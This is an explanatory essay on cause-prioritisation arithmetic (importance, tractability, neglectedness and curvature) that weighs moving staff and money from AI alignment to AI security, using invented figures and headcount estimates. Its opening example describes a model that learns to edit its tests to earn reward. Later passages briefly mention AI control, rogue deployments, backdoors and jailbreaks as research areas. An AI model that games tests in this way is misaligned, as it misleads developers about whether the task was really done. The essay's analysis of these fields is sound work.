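# Using neglectedness arithmetic to argue for moving resources from alignment to AI security

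## The argument and the framework behind it

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm. Two of its branches, alignment research and AI security, draw on some of the same donors and staff. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. AI security protects AI models, code and computing hardware from theft, tampering and unauthorized use. Some people in the field argue that because far fewer people work on security than on alignment, an extra person or dollar would do more good in security. Their argument uses a framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good.

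Suppose a company trains a model to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The model may learn to edit the tests, since that earns the reward too. An alignment researcher would look for a training method that makes the model actually repair the program. A security engineer would try to prevent people from stealing the model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and someone who steals the file can run the model without the developer's permission. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a 2026 career guide from a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact work, describes both exotic thefts, such as reading signals that leak from the chips, and mundane ones, such as an employee copying the files to a personal account.

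A donor who fears an AI catastrophe can give to alignment or AI security, and some machine-learning engineers could work in either. They can try to count the people and dollars in each field, but they have no common measure of results. Nobody can say how much risk last year's alignment papers removed, or how many thefts a better-guarded data centre prevented. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* offers its framework for cases where ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis is extremely hard, and gives original research as an example, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take.

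### Three ratios

The framework splits the good that an extra dollar does into three parts. Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, writes them out as ratios:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ proportional increase in resources
- Neglectedness = proportional increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

"Share of the problem solved" is the denominator of importance and the numerator of tractability, so it cancels when the ratios are multiplied. "Proportional increase in resources" cancels between tractability and neglectedness in the same way. The product is the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal return. Kwa notes that replacing dollars with researcher-hours gives the marginal return on labour.

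To illustrate the steps with invented figures, suppose alignment has A = 500 full-time equivalents (FTE, each equivalent to one person working full time) and security has S = 50. Solving either problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, so each percentage point solved is worth 10 units. In either field, 1% more staff solves a further 0.1 percentage points of the problem.

| Invented figures | Alignment (A = 500) | Security (S = 50) |
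|---|---|---|
| Importance: good per percentage point solved | 10 | 10 |
| Tractability: percentage points solved per 1% more staff | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Neglectedness: % more staff per extra worker | 0.2 | 2 |
| Product: good per extra worker | 0.2 | 2 |

Importance times tractability gives the value weight, V, which is the good done per proportional increase in a field's resources. V_A is the weight for alignment and V_S is the weight for security. Here both fields gain 1 unit of good for each 1% of growth, or 100 units per 100%, so V_A and V_S are both 100. Dividing each weight by the field's headcount gives the bottom row again, with 100/500 = 0.2 for alignment and 100/50 = 2 for security.

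The example gives both fields the same importance and tractability, so the tenfold gap in the bottom row comes entirely from the difference in headcount. Multiplying the factors adds no information. Their units cancel by definition, and the result is only as reliable as the inputs.

By 80,000 Hours' own standard, a tenfold shortage of security staff would not settle the comparison, even if everything else were equal. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points represent a tenfold difference, then adds the scores, so the security field in the example leads by two points. It says it is reasonably confident in a comparison only when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call.

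### Where the framework came from

The idea began as a way for a funder to find causes that other funders had missed. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, ran a project called GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now operates as Coefficient Giving. *GiveWell Labs update and priority causes* (Open Philanthropy, 2012) proposed choosing causes by their potential impact and by how far other philanthropists underinvested in them. Of the 82 foundations the staff had looked at, two worked on nuclear non-proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other global catastrophic risk except climate change. GiveWell (2013) described its target as causes where philanthropic funding and presence were unusually low relative to importance, tractability and the opportunities available.

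In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* (2014), Holden Karnofsky treated importance, tractability and crowdedness as separate criteria and did not multiply them. He wrote that his team could assess all three only at "fairly low resolution", and that they overlapped, since gaps in existing efforts are a reason to expect progress. He also pointed out that a field can be crowded in one respect and empty in another, for example with plenty of money from interest groups and very little from philanthropy. AI security may well be such a field, because AI companies have their own reasons to guard their models.

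The version with units came soon afterwards. *ITN framework* (importance, tractability and neglectedness), an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits it to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who developed it in late 2014. 80,000 Hours later published it with the factors named scale, solvability and neglectedness. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* describes a 2017 revision that replaced the qualitative solvability score with the share of a problem that doubling resources would solve. That change made it possible to use a headcount as an input to a calculation. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability*, an introductory post, says that few people do the calculation and stresses that the framework is an equation, even though it looks like a checklist.

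Coefficient Giving, the funder where the framework started, has moved some way from neglectedness over the past decade. It now puts significantly more weight on importance and will fund work in a crowded field if the problem is big enough. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* still holds that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, but its example shows why the factors have to be considered together. Cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and receives roughly a hundred times the annual research funding. An extra dollar is therefore a hundred times larger relative to existing funding for tuberculosis than for cancer, but tuberculosis is an eighth of the size as a problem. If the two diseases were equally tractable and only deaths counted, a dollar for tuberculosis would do about twelve times as much good as a dollar for cancer.

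*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes equalizing marginal returns, a companion principle from the same organization's global health and wellbeing work. A funder who follows it shifts money towards the cause with the higher marginal return until the last dollar in each does the same amount of good. The argument for moving resources from alignment to security applies this rule to two fields within AI safety.

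### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the case runs as follows.

1. Far fewer people work on AI security than on alignment, so S is much smaller than A.
2. In both fields, each further worker or dollar adds less than the one before.
3. The same proportional increase does about as much good in either field, so V_S is close to V_A.
4. Workers and money can move from alignment to security and keep most of their usefulness.
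5. Therefore moving some of them would do more good than leaving them where they are.

The headcount is harder to check than it sounds, because one has to apply the same rule of inclusion to both fields and decide what share of a large company's security department works on the relevant problem (the relevance weight, w). Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced the part of AI security she cares most about, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 FTE. Her estimate covers a shortlist of five problems, including protecting model weights and verifying how others use computing hardware. She left other security work off the list partly because it already had funding and talent, so the low count partly reflects how she drew up the list. 80,000 Hours warns more generally that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to score better than a broad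 one, and that a motivated person could make a problem look more pressing by redefining it.

The curvature (η) of a field's returns is how fast marginal returns fall as the field grows. It determines whether a field with a tenth of the staff has ten times the marginal returns, three times, or the same. The usual assumption is logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of resources yields the same amount of progress. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern, but allows that returns might increase at very small scales. A field of 50 people is small enough that this might apply.

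The premise that the two fields have similar value has the least support. It requires an estimate of V_S relative to V_A, which headcounts can't provide. Kwa argues that, under logarithmic returns, most problems people seriously consider fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. Even if he is right, the fields could differ in tractability by much more than a tenfold difference in staff, in either direction.

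Accounting for mobility takes two more numbers. The conversion factor, c, is how much work a person who changes fields delivers relative to someone established in the new field. The displacement rate, d, applies to money and is the share of an outside dollar that is cancelled because a company or another funder spends less. Some evidence about c already exists, and it poses a problem for the argument. 80,000 Hours recommends AI security mainly to people who have worked in information security, because most people find it much easier to pick up the AI context than to build the security skills. If so, the best recruits now work in banks, cloud companies and intelligence agencies rather than on alignment teams.

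The list omits one condition. Neglectedness is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons, as 80,000 Hours notes. If outside donors give little to AI security because they expect the developers to pay for it, the low figure may reflect a sensible division of labour, and one would have to find out which protections the developers will not buy.

### Three different conclusions

The numbered argument concludes that resources should move from alignment to security. People who cite the shortage of security workers often want to defend a weaker claim, which requires fewer premises.

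The most modest conclusion is that more people should enter AI security, wherever they come from. Chaver argues for this in a post that gives her own view, not her employer's. She wants mid-career security engineers from frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), large cloud firms and national security agencies, along with people who have built the infrastructure that AI models run on. Her case rests mostly on neglectedness, but she adds that security problems are well defined, that many of the techniques already exist, and that the work matters most if nobody solves alignment in time. She also lists objections that she calls reasonable. A superintelligent AI might get past any protection, other subfields may be even smaller and just as important, and better security might concentrate power in the hands of whoever controls the models or provoke a rival into striking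 first.

This conclusion does not require comparing security with alignment. In the invented example, an experienced engineer who leaves a bank for AI security adds 2 units of good, and alignment loses nothing. The relevant comparison is between that gain and the value of the engineer's work at the bank.

A stronger conclusion is that new money should favour security over alignment. The closest published case for this is a talk titled *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. RAND, an American research institute, grades the protection of AI models from SL1, enough to stop amateur attackers, to SL5, enough to stop the most capable states. According to a summary, the talk placed most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 at the time, said that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, and called for massive investment through a government-industry partnership. This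 supports spending a great deal on security, but does not show that an extra dollar would do more good there than in alignment.

Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, argues that new money should go to alignment. He estimates that the world spends less than $400 million a year on it, about 0.3% of the venture capital that went into AI start-ups in 2024. He proposes a government-backed Global Alignment Fund and calculates that alignment funding would rise almost tenfold if 11 countries that have or plan AI safety institutes each contributed 1% of their government research spending. He also argues from neglectedness, reasoning that because spending is very low, cheap opportunities should remain. But he compares alignment with the AI industry, whereas the case for security compares security with alignment. Both fields can be short of money relative to the industry.

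Fox also draws the boundary differently, counting as alignment both robustness against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and AI control (using monitoring and restricted access to stop a possibly misaligned AI from doing damage). 80,000 Hours puts AI control under security, and two of Chaver's five problems are AI control problems. Someone who builds such monitors could count towards alignment in one estimate and security in another. A narrower definition of alignment can also make it look as neglected as security. *PSA*, a short 2026 post, contends that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, though it takes no position on whether that is bad and describes the rest of AI safety as serving the same end less directly.

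The strongest conclusion is that people and grants now in alignment should move to security. Nobody appears to have argued for this in print. Reconstructing the argument requires combining a headcount like Chaver's with the ratios from 80,000 Hours, then adding the premises about similar value and mobility, which neither source defends.

The invented figures show how heavily the reconstruction depends on those two premises. When an alignment researcher moves, alignment loses 0.2 units and security gains 2 units multiplied by the conversion factor. If she delivers half as much as an established security engineer, security gains 1 unit and the move looks excellent. But if a proportional increase in alignment is worth five times as much as the same increase in security, the loss to alignment is also worth 1 unit. The tenfold gap in staffing then gives her no reason to move, though the engineer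 from the bank still has one.

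## From a headcount to a marginal return

If returns are logarithmic, the total good a field does is V ln x, where x is the amount of work in the field, measured here by headcount, V is the value weight, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of x then adds the same amount of good. The marginal return is the slope of this curve, V/x, so a newcomer adds about V/50 to a field of 50 people and about V/600 to a field of 600.

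Security has the higher marginal return when V_S/S exceeds V_A/A. Rearranged, the condition is

(V_S/V_A) × (A/S) > 1

With A = 600 and S = 50, round numbers that depend heavily on whom one counts, A/S is 12. If the value weights are equal, the next worker does 12 times as much good in security as in alignment. If alignment's weight is more than 12 times security's, the next worker does more good in alignment.

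At a field's present size, the marginal return equals V/x by definition. The logarithmic assumption adds that V stays the same as the field grows. If V tends to be larger in larger fields, dividing by the headcount exaggerates the case for the smaller field.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who defined the framework's units, defends the assumption by arguing from our ignorance of how hard some problems are. In a 2014 post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he considers problems such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the work required. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty, D, and that any effort less than D achieves nothing, while effort equal to D solves the whole problem. As a rough test, he counts us as ignorant of a problem's difficulty if no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance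 of containing D.

Someone that ignorant has little reason to think that D lies between 100 and 1,000 worker-years and not between 1,000 and 10,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore treats every tenfold range as equally likely, between a lowest and a highest plausible difficulty. The chance that an effort of x solves the problem is then

ln(x/lowest) ÷ ln(highest/lowest)

Suppose the lowest plausible difficulty is 10 worker-years and the highest is 100,000 (both limits are invented). That range contains four tenfold steps, each with a quarter of the probability. Going from 10 to 100 worker-years therefore adds as much chance of success as going from 10,000 to 100,000, with a thousandth of the work. If x worker-years have already been done, one more adds a chance of 1 ÷ (x × ln(highest/lowest)), so returns are higher in a smaller field.

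By the same formula, V is the value of solving the problem divided by ln(highest/lowest), so it falls as the range of plausible difficulties widens. The earlier invented figures, 1,000 units for a full solution and 0.1 percentage points for each 1% of growth, imply that the problem's difficulty could lie anywhere in a 22,000-fold range. Later that year, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) developed this into a formula for the expected benefit of research per dollar, with a mathematical definition of tractability.

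If a field has put in x worker-years without success, D must be larger than x, and the chance of success from one more worker-year rises to 1 ÷ (x × ln(highest/x)). With the limits above, and 600 worker-years already spent on alignment and 50 on security, security's advantage drops from a factor of 12 to about 8. It drops because alignment has ruled out more of the range, so each further year of alignment work has a better chance than the simple formula implies.

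The x in this model is also the total effort put into a field so far, whereas a headcount measures the current rate of work. The ratio between the two fields is the same by either measure if both have grown at the same steady percentage rate. If security has grown faster, it has less accumulated effort per current worker, so the headcount understates its advantage.

How convincing the argument is depends on how little one knows about the problem. A commenter on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gives the COVID vaccine as a case where people knew more than that. In the commenter's example, going from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced a vaccine and distributed it to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion could. A LessWrong reader of *How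 to treat problems of unknown difficulty* doubted that technical progress is all or nothing, and asked whether the difficulties of any set of solved problems had ever followed a Pareto distribution. Cotton-Barratt discusses that distribution as an alternative model, and it also makes the chance of success from one more worker-year proportional to 1/x.

This creates some tension within the case for security. Chaver recommends the field partly because its problems are well defined and many of the techniques already exist. But Cotton-Barratt contrasts his one-off problems with engineering that repeats a known task, where people can estimate the cost fairly well. If hardening a data centre is mostly that kind of engineering, his argument gives little reason to expect logarithmic returns from it. The work may still be an excellent use of money, but that would depend on its cost and benefit much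 more than on how many people already do it. Alignment fits his model better because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

Most fields contain many problems, and a companion post by Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to them. Suppose the difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones. A field then has about as many problems that take 1 to 10 worker-years as problems that take 10 to 100. Researchers who start with the easiest get the same benefit from each batch, but the harder batch takes ten times as much work. The argument also requires that no single discovery be far more valuable than the rest, and alignment could fail this condition if one insight turned out to solve most of the problem.

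There is some evidence that fields have logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady pace while the resources spent on science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, though other causes may explain part of it.

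### Other curvatures

Curvature, η, makes it possible to drop the logarithmic assumption. If the marginal return is V/x^η, security beats alignment when

(V_S/V_A) × (A/S)^η > 1

The value weights now have to compare the two fields at equal size, since for any η other than 1 the good done per proportional increase changes as a field grows. With equal weights, the running example gives these results:

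| Curvature (η) | Marginal return after a field doubles | Security's advantage when A/S = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 1 |
| 0.5 | 71% of what it was | 3.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 12 |
| 2 | 25% | 144 |

At η = 0, the size of a field doesn't affect how much one more person adds. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each person you pay hauls away about as much as the last. At η = 2, the total good approaches a limit as staff are added, as it might in a field with a few urgent repairs and little else to do.

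The evidence for a value below 1 is thin but relevant to a field as young as AI security. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number. The first-rate group grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields and with the square root of the total in new ones. A square root corresponds to η = 0.5, which would cut security's advantage from 12 to 3.5. Cotton-Barratt adds that counting first-rate contributors may be a poor way to measure progress.

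Cotton-Barratt's simulations also produced slower declines in marginal return. In one, a field has 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers spread their effort evenly over the unsolved ones. When total effort doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000, the marginal return fell by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give. This is equivalent to an η of about 0.5. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9, or an η of about 0.9. Cotton-Barratt thinks the effect is largely an artefact, because the simulated researchers run out of problems, while real fields tend to find more questions as they grow.

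### How many people should move

A ratio of 12 compares the value of one more worker in each field, so it does not mean that everyone should switch. Suppose a planner could assign all 650 people in the example freely, with no loss of productivity when someone changes field. Under logarithmic returns, the planner should staff each field in proportion to its value weight, so that V_A/A equals V_S/S.

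If the weights are equal, each field should have 325 people, so 275 should move from alignment to security. If alignment's weight is three times security's, security should have a quarter of the total, so about 112 people should move. If alignment's weight is twelve times security's, the present split of 600 people in alignment and 50 in security is best. If it is more than twelve times, people should move from security to alignment.

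The gain from each move also shrinks along the way. With both value weights at an invented 100 units:

| People already moved | Security gains from the next mover | Alignment loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 275 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |

Each additional move does less good mostly because security is growing. Alignment is large enough to lose 50 people without much change in the value of one more person there. Moving all 275 people produces about 126 units of good, of which the first 50 moves account for 61 and the last 75 for about 5. So even someone who fully accepts the premises has a strong reason to want the first few dozen moves, but almost no reason to care whether 200 or 275 people move.

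People who act separately on an old headcount could also overshoot. If 400 alignment researchers all read that security was 12 times better and switched, alignment would be left with 200 people and security would have 450. The next worker would then do more than twice as much good in alignment as in security.

Curvature changes these targets unless the weights are equal, in which case any positive η gives 325 people in each field. When alignment's weight is three times security's, η = 0.5 implies that only 15 people should move, and η = 2 implies about 188. Productivity losses affect the target less than one might expect. With logarithmic returns, equal weights and a conversion factor of 0.5, meaning each mover does half the work of an established security engineer, 250 people should still move, but the total gain drops from 126 units to 71.

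### Average and marginal returns

One field can have a higher average return than another but a lower marginal return. A field's average return is everything it has achieved divided by everything it has spent, and people often judge a field by that record.

For example, suppose alignment still has 600 people and security 50, but alignment's value weight is 1,000 and security's is 100. Under the logarithmic formula, alignment has produced 1,000 × ln 600, or about 6,400 units, which is 10.7 per worker. Security has produced 100 × ln 50, or about 390 units, which is 7.8 per worker. But the next worker would add 1,000/600, or about 1.7 units, in alignment and 100/50, or 2 units, in security. A donor who chose the field with the higher average would therefore choose the wrong one, because alignment's average is raised by its early, most productive work, which has already been done.

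Cotton-Barratt gives another reason to distrust averages in research. If one group doesn't make a discovery now, another probably will later, so funding the work today mostly brings the discovery forward. He shows how to use a trend to estimate the value of a small increase in spending. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade, then each 3% increase in spending adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy. A similar calculation would yield V_A and V_S directly, but it requires a measure of progress, and neither alignment nor AI security has one comparable to life expectancy.

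Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this is about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. Turning this comparison of totals into a claim about the next dollar would require weighting the value of each cause and estimating how quickly returns diminish as funding grows, which Coefficient Giving does not attempt. The AI total also combines safety with security, so it can't help decide how to divide money between them.

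The post also gives a figure for marginal returns. Coefficient Giving says it can typically point outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Both sets of grants go to the same field, so its size cannot explain the gap. The gap depends mostly on who is giving. Good Ventures declines some promising grants, and certain conservative policy groups may be a poor fit for it. A group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European funders. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Outside donors may also spot opportunities that a dominant funder has missed.

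The estimate comes from an organization that is trying to recruit donors, and the post gives no calculation for it. But if it is roughly right, who the donor is can matter as much as the gap between two fields at η = 0.5. Coefficient Giving also says it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work. In the formula, that would be an increase in V_A over time, which can leave a field with better opportunities than it had when it was smaller.

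### How far tractability can vary

If the headcounts favour security by a factor of 12, a defender of alignment needs value weights that favour alignment by at least as much. Tractability could account for part of that difference, but Kwa argues that there is a limit to how much.

Kwa's baseline is a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that. With a thousand times the resources, he says, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, an open question in mathematics. A single doubling would almost certainly solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and problems that easy rarely stay both important and neglected.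 Most problems therefore fall within a factor of 10 of the baseline in either direction, a hundredfold range.

Cotton-Barratt's model helps explain the limits of Kwa's range. A 10% chance per doubling means the plausible difficulties span ten doublings, or about three orders of magnitude. The top of the range applies when someone already knows the difficulty to within a factor of two. At the bottom, a 1% chance per doubling implies a spread of about thirty orders of magnitude, and hardly anyone is that uncertain about a problem they know to be solvable.

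That last condition matters for alignment because Kwa excludes problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody has a plan for solving, such as teleportation. In 2022, one commenter connected this to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organization that reportedly saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem at the time. If that view is correct, alignment could be far less tractable than Kwa's range allows, and the case for moving people out of it becomes much stronger. Another commenter, who had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organizations to fund, suggested that very neglected fields often have some hidden obstacle.

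The 2025 post *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, about back-of-the-envelope calculations of this kind, urges care with the idea that tractability doesn't differ much. It also warns against measuring importance for a broad version of a problem and resources for a narrow one. For example, a count of 50 people working on five security problems should be paired with the value of solving those five, not the value of preventing every theft or misuse of AI.

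### Objections to neglectedness

*Against neglectedness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the arithmetic itself. The formula breaks down when nobody works on a problem, because the first worker is then an infinite percentage increase. Its intermediate terms also cancel, so the essay argues that one could just as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in Westeros. It also objects that the percentage depends on what other people gave earlier. Giving $100 to a charity that has received $100,000 is a 0.1% increase, while giving $200 to one that has received $1 million is only a 0.02% increase.

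80,000 Hours replied to an early draft that its solvability factor is an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes like the one economists use to relate prices to demand. The essay's author answered that a new label doesn't change the components. In the example of the two gifts, 80,000 Hours' reply works if returns are logarithmic. For problems with equal value weights, the $200 then does a fifth as much good as the $100, as the percentages indicate. With η = 0.5 it would do about 63% as much, and with constant returns twice as much. The dispute is therefore about how fast returns fall, which algebra can't settle.

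Commenters answered the other two complaints. One pointed out that the framework works well when an addition is small relative to what is already there, and one more worker adds only 2% to a field of 50. The same commenter defended the cancelling terms because splitting up the marginal return is meant to produce pieces that are easier to estimate. That defence is reasonable when the pieces are in fact easier, but a funder who can directly judge a security tool's cost and how many developers would adopt it doesn't need to know how many other people work in the field.

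Another commenter found an error in the use of doublings. In the comment's example, villagers have each received $2,000, and another $1,000 would give each of them 3 units of benefit. Halving the benefit of a doubling to $4,000 predicts only 2.5 units, because the second $1,000 is worth less than the first. Under logarithmic returns, this shortcut understates the benefit of a small addition by about 31%. The understatement is proportionally the same for alignment and security, so it doesn't change the comparison between them.

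*Against neglectedness* also describes problems with clustered value, where almost all the benefit comes when the last piece of work is finished. It gives friendly AI research as a possible example, because a small error could still lead to catastrophe. It argues that if a fixed amount of work is necessary, every hour of it is worth the same. But Cotton-Barratt's model also starts with a problem where effort has no value until it reaches D, and he still derives logarithmic returns because nobody knows where D is. The objection is sound when people know roughly how much work remains.

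The essay's point about slopes is harder to answer. According to the essay, returns should fall more slowly in larger problems, such as building a robust system of global governance, than in smaller ones, such as eliminating a single parasitic disease, because larger problems contain more easy work. If the same holds here, alignment and security each need their own η, and no single power of 12 can summarize the comparison. The essay also argues that a few unusual people solve a disproportionate share of problems, so a person's fit with a field can matter more than the field's size. The average in the table of movers is therefore a poor guide for an alignment researcher who is unusually good at the work.

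*Replace neglectedness* objects to the assumption that returns always fall. It gives the examples of people resettling empty land, who need a minimum number to survive, and protesters who always join the smallest demonstration, so that none ever becomes large enough to matter. Feng, also writing on the forum, considers neglectedness a valid criterion where benefits are modular, additive and independent, as with bed nets against malaria, but less reliable where one project affects the value of another. Increasing returns would matter a lot for a field of 50 people. *Replace neglectedness* proposes using "leverage" instead, defined as the difference one more person makes. This avoids the false assumption, but leverage is a new name for the quantity everyone is trying to estimate, and the post offers no way to estimate it.

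The people who decide where staff and money go may also know something that an outside observer doesn't. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models the good done by a cause as (P + u) ln r, where r is the resources it receives, P is its importance and tractability as the observer perceives them, and u is whatever the observer has missed. If other funders chose at random, u would average out to zero and the observer could safely estimate the marginal return as P/r. If they are partly informed, well-funded causes will tend to have a higher u, and the observer will overrate the neglected ones. If every funder shared the observer's values and knew all the relevant facts, they would already have moved money until marginal returns were equal, and the size of a cause would not help predict its marginal return.

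In the running example, having 600 people in alignment and 50 in security is the best split if alignment's value weight is twelve times security's. Someone who trusted the present allocation completely would infer that ratio. Someone who judged the weights equal, but gave the allocation as much credence as their own judgement, might settle on a ratio of about 3.5, the geometric midpoint between 1 and 12. Security's advantage would then drop from 12 to about 3.5, and the number of people who should move from alignment to security would drop from 275 to about 96.

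The post suggests looking for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, such as other funders having different values from one's own. AI security is plausibly one of them. If security skills are as hard to acquire as 80,000 Hours believes, a shortage of qualified people would keep the field small however valuable the work was, and the low headcount would be weak evidence against the work's value.

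## Whom to count on each side

The figures of 600 and 50 come from counts that use very different criteria for whom to include. The 600 is an estimate of everyone doing technical AI safety work, a wider category than alignment. The 50 is the middle of Chaver's range for the number of people working on her five shortlisted security problems. Other defensible criteria can lower the ratio from 12 to about 1 or less.

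### Who works on AI security

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver began with the security problems she considered relevant to global catastrophic risk. For each problem, she listed the organizations working on it and estimated how many people at each contributed to relevant projects. She calls the investigation relatively shallow and expects she missed independent researchers and unpublished work. She left out anything that depends heavily on machine-learning research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

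Her results fill twelve rows. An asterisk below marks a label inferred from her example solutions or from her other remarks.

| Area | Estimated contributors | On her shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights and algorithms from theft | 30–40 | yes |
| Protecting models from tampering* | 30–50 | yes |
| Preventing misuse of stolen or open models* | 2–10 | yes |
| Verifying how others use computing hardware* | 20–30 | yes |
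| Using untrusted AI labour safely* | 5–15 | yes |
| Detecting and stopping rogue deployments* | 1–5 | yes |
| Red-teaming, or attacking models to find their weaknesses* | 200 | no |
| Testing how well AI can hack* | 70–80 | no |
| Tracking AI-enabled attacks* | 5–10 | no |
| Securing critical infrastructure | 150–200 | no |
| Securing code written by AI | 120–150 | no |
| Watermarks and proof of origin for digital media | 150–200 | no |
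| Total | 783–990 | |

A rogue deployment is an AI system running without its developer's oversight. The shortlist has six rows for five problems because Chaver treats theft and tampering as one problem. The rows total 88 to 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, which fits her figure of about 120. About seven in eight people in the table work on something outside the shortlist.

Chaver converts the 120 contributors into 40 to 60 FTE, so she assumes that they spend a third to a half of their time on these problems. Applying the same fractions to all twelve rows gives about 260 to 495 FTE. Those fractions may be too low for the larger areas, since someone at a company that sells red-teaming could easily do it full time. If everyone outside the shortlist worked full time, the total would be 735 to 900 FTE.

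Much of this work falls outside the definition of AI security. One of Chaver's examples under critical infrastructure is rewriting old software in Rust, a programming language that rules out some common bugs. That would help a power company survive an AI-assisted attack, but it would not help stop anyone from stealing a model. Watermarks don't protect models either. Red-teaming is harder to classify, because a jailbreak is arguably a form of unauthorized use. Adding red-teaming to the shortlist gives 288 to 350 contributors, or roughly 95 to 175 FTE. Values of S from about 50 to about 175 are therefore defensible under the definition, and values near 500 are defensible if it is relaxed.

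Chaver also counted only the people on relevant projects, not each organization's whole staff. This matters a lot for firms that do many kinds of security work. Trail of Bits, for example, is one of several organizations she names under AI-written code, a row she estimates at 120 to 150 people in total. Guido (2026), who runs the company, writes in *How we made Trail of Bits AI-Native (so far)* that it has 150 people, so counting all of them would reach the top of her range without including any other organization.

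Her figure of 120 covers people who have significantly advanced these problems "with regards to existential risk", which may exclude those who do similar work for other reasons. *Key problems in AI infrastructure*, a companion to the shortlist, says that research on creating and detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that someone trains into a model and can trigger later) is popular in academia, and that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, encourages it through a project called TrojAI. Given that interest and support, probably more people work on backdoors than the 30 to 50 in Chaver's row for tampering.

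Whether to include those academics depends on the purpose of the count. A funder who wants to know how many people share a concern about AI catastrophe can leave them out. But they should be included when estimating marginal returns, with the relevance weight, w, reflecting how far their results apply, because returns diminish as work gets done, whatever the motive. A researcher who finds an easy way to detect backdoors has used up that opportunity even if she wasn't worried about catastrophe. The developers' own security staff should be counted the same way.

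### Who works on alignment

The figure of 600 comes from a September 2025 tally of AI safety organizations. Its author used an AI research tool to help find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated the FTE at each. The technical list has 68 active organizations with 620 FTE, which the author rounds to 600. A separate list of 45 organizations working on policy, governance and advocacy has 489 FTE, rounded to 500.

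The technical list has 21 FTE under AI security, at five organizations including Palisade Research and Gray Swan AI, and 11 under AI control, 10 of them at Redwood Research. The ratio of 600 to 50 counts these 32 people towards alignment, but they could equally count as security staff, and some may also be among Chaver's 120.

Moving them to the security side cuts the technical total by 5%, from 620 to 588. If Chaver had not already counted any of them, the move would also raise the security total by 64%, from 50 to 82, and the ratio would drop from 12.4 to 7.2. If she had already counted all of them, the ratio would only drop to 11.8. Small classification errors matter far more on the security side because that field is so small.

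The list also includes 100 FTE who mainly evaluate models, half of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, and 5 who forecast AI progress. Evaluators may discover that a model is misaligned, but most of them are not trying to align it. Excluding evaluation, forecasting, security and control leaves about 480 FTE. Apart Research appears twice, at 10 and at 40 FTE, so the actual number may be closer to 450.

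Other errors probably make the tally too low. It lists 40 FTE at Anthropic (all under interpretability), 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, though these companies also employ people who train models to behave as intended. An academic who works on technical safety commented that much of the research happens at organizations that don't call themselves AI safety organizations, including Chinese institutes and university groups. The tally's author agreed that it counts people at AI safety organizations and is only a proxy for the field.

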